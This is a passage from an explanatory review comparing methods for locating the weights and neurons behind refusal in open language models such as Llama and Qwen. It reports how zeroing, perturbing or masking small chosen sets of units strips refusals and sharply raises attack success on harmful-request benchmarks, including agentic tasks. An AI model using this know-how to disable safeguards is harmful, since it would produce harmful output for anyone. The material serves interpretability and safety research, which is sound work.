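Wei and colleagues found that the safety and utility sets overlap least in MLP layers. This does not show that refusal weights are most common there, so the finding does not belong in this comparison. Suppose one layer has 1,000 safety weights, half of which also serve utility, and another has ten, none of which do. The second layer has less overlap, but the first has 50 times as many safety-only weights.

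### The same effect on refusal

The most important test is whether changing the chosen weights changes refusal. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful prompts after Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows that each method chose. Since these rows are supposed to promote compliance, zeroing them should increase refusals. The table's last row is their layer-matched random control.

| Choice of rows | Hate | Crime | Adult content | Medical | Legal |
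|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 82% | 91% | 49% | 74% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 84% | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| Average of the two | 85% | 95% | 53% | 80% | 38% |
| Mean activation | 12% | 8% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Random | 38% | 30% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Random, matched to LRP by layer | 27% | 26% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |

Before any edit, the model refused 49% of the prompts about hate and 2% of the legal ones. Editing the rows chosen by either LRP or integrated gradients raised both rates substantially, though the two methods chose mostly different rows. Editing the matched random rows lowered refusals of the hate prompts to 27%, so the effect depends on which rows LRP chose within each layer, not just on the layers.

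The reported edits are the best of 36 combinations of settings, so their rates look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. The gap between LRP and its matched control was at least 45 percentage points for every kind of request, which is too large to be explained by choosing the best settings.

Zeroing the rows selected by mean activation had the opposite of the intended effect. Mean activation ranks rows by the size of their output, regardless of whether that output helps or hinders refusal. Eswar and colleagues suggest that zeroing these rows removed parts that support refusal without removing many that promote compliance.

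The successful edits were not very precise. They kept refusals of ordinary matched prompts low, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. Edits for hate and crime also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, originally 51%, by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits had to zero 10% of all rows, and the model then solved none of the mathematics problems.

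Integrated gradients beat LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method won five of the ten. A result on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict which method will work better on another.

### Adding noise instead of deleting

Qi and colleagues compared ESI with SNIP and Wanda by adding random noise to the chosen weights instead of zeroing them. They also included GMT, which ranks weights by the gradient alone, and SN, which Li and colleagues call SafeNeuron. They computed every score on AdvBench, then tested on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, whose requests are hidden inside elaborate prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

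The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after adding noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

| Choice of weights | Llama-3, HarmBench | Llama-3, WildJailbreak | Qwen3, HarmBench | Qwen3, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15.3 | 30.5 | 3.2 | 30.3 |
| Random | 15.6 | 31.6 | 3.5 | 30.1 |
| SN | 28.5 | 38.8 | 10.5 | 31.0 |
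| GMT | 32.4 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 32.5 |
| Wanda | 36.8 | 48.0 | 7.5 | 33.5 |
| SNIP | 37.6 | 50.5 | 9.8 | 34.8 |
| ESI | 59.1 | 67.5 | 24.2 | 50.6 |

ESI gave the highest ASR in all 80 comparisons, which covered eight models, two test sets and five set sizes from 0.1% to 5% of the weights. Most of its effect came from a small number of weights. In the Llama-3 model, HarmBench ASR was already 42.4% with noise in the top 0.1% of weights, and it rose only from 59.1% to 62.0% when the noise was extended from the top 1% to the top 5%. SNIP and Wanda were often within a few points of each other. Such small gaps may not be reliable, since random noise that should have had almost no effect lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's ASR on WildJailbreak from 34.2% to 31.5%.

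ESI may have an advantage over scores designed for deletion when the test adds noise to weights. Suppose weight A is 0.04 with a gradient of 1, and weight B is 0.01 with a gradient of 2. Deleting A should change the loss by about 0.04 and deleting B by about 0.02, so SNIP ranks A first. Noise with a typical size of 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.01 through A and 0.02 through B, so B matters more under noise. If the noise has the same size everywhere, SNIP and Wanda select some large weights that the noise barely affects.

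But that can't be the whole explanation. GMT ranks weights by gradient alone, which assumes that every weight changes by the same amount, so noise of equal size should suit it best. Yet GMT did worse than SNIP in all 80 comparisons. The noise might instead have been proportional to each weight, which would suit SNIP, or to the spread of a group of weights, which would suit ESI. Qi and colleagues do not state the size of the noise or how they scaled it.

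ESI also differs from GMT in two ways. It uses a judge's safety rating instead of the loss on a fixed text, and it multiplies the gradient by a standard deviation. These changes weren't tested separately, so either could be responsible for ESI's lead.

A second-order approximation shows what the noise test actually measures. Let S be the model's expected safety value and ν the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise in each weight is independent and averages zero, the gradient terms and all the interactions between different weights cancel on average, leaving

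average change in S ≈ ½ · ν² · sum over the chosen weights of ∂²S/∂θ_i²

The remaining term is the curvature of S for each weight, which none of the scores calculates. Deletion, by contrast, moves every weight in a known direction, so the gradients and interactions also affect the change in S. A set of weights could therefore do well under noise and badly under deletion, or the reverse. Zeroing the same sets would have been a useful second test.

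Nonsense replies lower the ASR, and general ability under noise wasn't measured, so the results for the weaker scores are hard to interpret, as they are for ESI. Adding noise to the weights SNIP selected gave an ASR of 37.6%. This could mean that most refusals survived the noise, which would suggest that SNIP missed the important weights, or that the model was so damaged that many of its answers were useless, which would suggest that SNIP found important ones.

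They also trained the chosen weights instead of damaging them. The base version of Llama-3-8B complied with 41.2% of HarmBench requests. Training only the top 1% of its weights by ESI on refusals for 100 steps lowered the ASR to 5.2%, compared with 17.0% for weights chosen by SN and 32.7% for a random 1%. Training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. In this kind of experiment they did measure performance on mathematics, knowledge and coding, which stayed close to that of the original models.

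This shows that ESI finds weights through which a model can quickly learn to refuse but, as with NeST, it doesn't show that those weights produced the model's earlier refusals. The comparison also leaves out GMT, which was designed for choosing which weights to train.

### Deleting the lowest-ranked weights

Low-scoring weights are supposed to have little effect, so deleting them should change the model less than deleting high-scoring ones. Wei and colleagues deleted the Llama-2-7B-chat weights with the lowest SNIP or Wanda scores on refusals. At levels of pruning that kept accuracy on ordinary tasks above 0.5, the model became slightly more resistant to both the decoding and suffix attacks, whereas deleting weights at random made it less resistant.

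Removing the directions that ActSVD ranked lowest also reduced the success of the decoding attack. Results for the suffix attack varied widely. Wei and colleagues suggest this was because they optimised the suffixes against the original model, so the same suffixes might not work on an altered one. That explanation also casts doubt on the apparent gain against suffixes after deleting individual weights, since a suffix can fail on an altered model even if the model's refusals are no stronger.

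They conclude that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety and that the result supports their scoring method. This seems doubtful, because SNIP takes an absolute value, so a weight that works strongly against refusal gets a high score.

A simpler explanation is that the calibration data consisted of short refusals. Pruning with that data keeps the weights needed to write "I am sorry" and removes others, including some that the model may need to write a harmful answer. The pruned model would then be more likely to refuse. If so, it should also refuse more harmless prompts, and deleting weights with low scores on ordinary text should not produce the same gain. The published comparison includes only random deletion, so it tests neither prediction.

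### Choosing the whole set at once

All the scores so far rate units separately, even if the researchers then change thousands of them together. Yu and colleagues instead learn a mask, by training the on/off switches for all the units together. Each switch has an adjustable number z, and the unit is on when

1/(1 + e^−z) > 0.5

As in their backdoor experiments, they learn two masks at once. One is meant to leave a large model that answers harmful requests but keeps its other abilities, and the other is meant to leave a small part that still refuses. Training took about half an hour for 100 passes through 100 examples.

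Training the switches is closely related to SNIP. At the start, every switch is on, and training calculates how the loss would change if a switch moved slightly towards off. Apart from the penalties, this is the same rate of change that SNIP uses, except that training keeps its sign and uses a different loss. Unlike SNIP, training recalculates the rate after other switches have gone off.

Recomputing scores after switching off some weights helps find backups, which can score low in the intact model. In the earlier model with two weights of 4, either of which is enough for refusal, SNIP gives each a score of about 0.001 when both are on. Once one is off, the other's score rises to 0.072, more than 50 times as high.

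Removing the learned set also raised the ASR on new kinds of request. On AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents that was not used in the training, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 6.3% to 94.2%, while its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 77.1% to 74.9%.

The size and contents of the set depended on which units Yu and colleagues allowed the method to switch off. These are the results for the Llama model, which originally scored 69.7% on the knowledge test:

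| Removed units | ASR on similar requests | ASR on AgentHarm | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of MLP neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| 0.32% of neurons, in attention and MLPs | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of attention heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

Removing only neurons worked at least as well as removing both heads and neurons, even though it removed fewer neurons. Removing only attention heads had a weaker effect and damaged knowledge more. This may mean that refusal relies heavily on the MLPs, or just that a whole attention head is too large a unit to separate refusal from other functions.

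Yu and colleagues also report the reverse test, keeping only the part of the Llama model they had linked to refusal, which has 0.32% of its heads and 1.38% of its neurons. The ASR was 0%, which they take as evidence that this part is sufficient for refusal. But a model with almost all its heads and neurons switched off would struggle to produce a coherent answer, and the judge, Llama Guard, would probably rate gibberish as safe. The share of clear refusals would be a better measure.

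The units kept to preserve refusal also differ from those removed to eliminate it. The removed set had nearly ten times as many heads and fewer neurons, so even a single training run produced two different sets of units behind refusal.

Their main experiments do not include SNIP or Wanda sets, so they don't show how much joint selection gains over ranking.

### Why sets with little in common can do the same job

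Eswar and colleagues explain the low overlap between LRP and integrated gradients by saying that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", so any one of many different sets of rows is enough to change refusal. They connect this with earlier evidence that several independent directions in a model's activations carry refusal.

In these experiments, zeroing either set of rows was enough to make the model comply less often, which is what happens when a behaviour needs both sets. The word "redundant" can therefore mislead, because it usually suggests backups. If the two sets were full backups for each other, zeroing either one would change little, since the other would take over.

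The two sets could, for instance, be stages of one process. Early rows might represent what the user is asking for, and later rows might use that to begin an answer, so damage at either stage would stop the model from complying. The locations in Llama-3.1-8B fit this idea, since integrated gradients favoured early layers and LRP favoured late ones. The locations in Qwen3-8B fit it less well, because both methods selected mainly early rows.

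Another possibility is that each row in a large pool pushes slightly towards compliance, and removing enough of them makes the model refuse, whichever ones are removed. If both methods chose their top 1% at random from the same pool, sharing 6% to 11% of their rows would imply that the pool contains about 9% to 17% of all rows in the model. Removing random rows from the whole model would then fail because most of them lie outside the pool. Real methods don't choose at random from a pool, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that two useful methods can have a very low IoU without any backups.

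Zeroing half of LRP's rows together with half of those from integrated gradients could distinguish these explanations. If many small contributions add up, this should have about as much effect as zeroing either full set. If the sets are two stages and each still works with half its rows zeroed, the effect should be much smaller.

The averaged ranking is a partial version of this test, because it favours rows that both methods rank fairly high. It raised refusals about as much as the better of the two methods for hate, crime, adult and medical requests, which fits the pool somewhat better. For legal requests, it did worse than either method.
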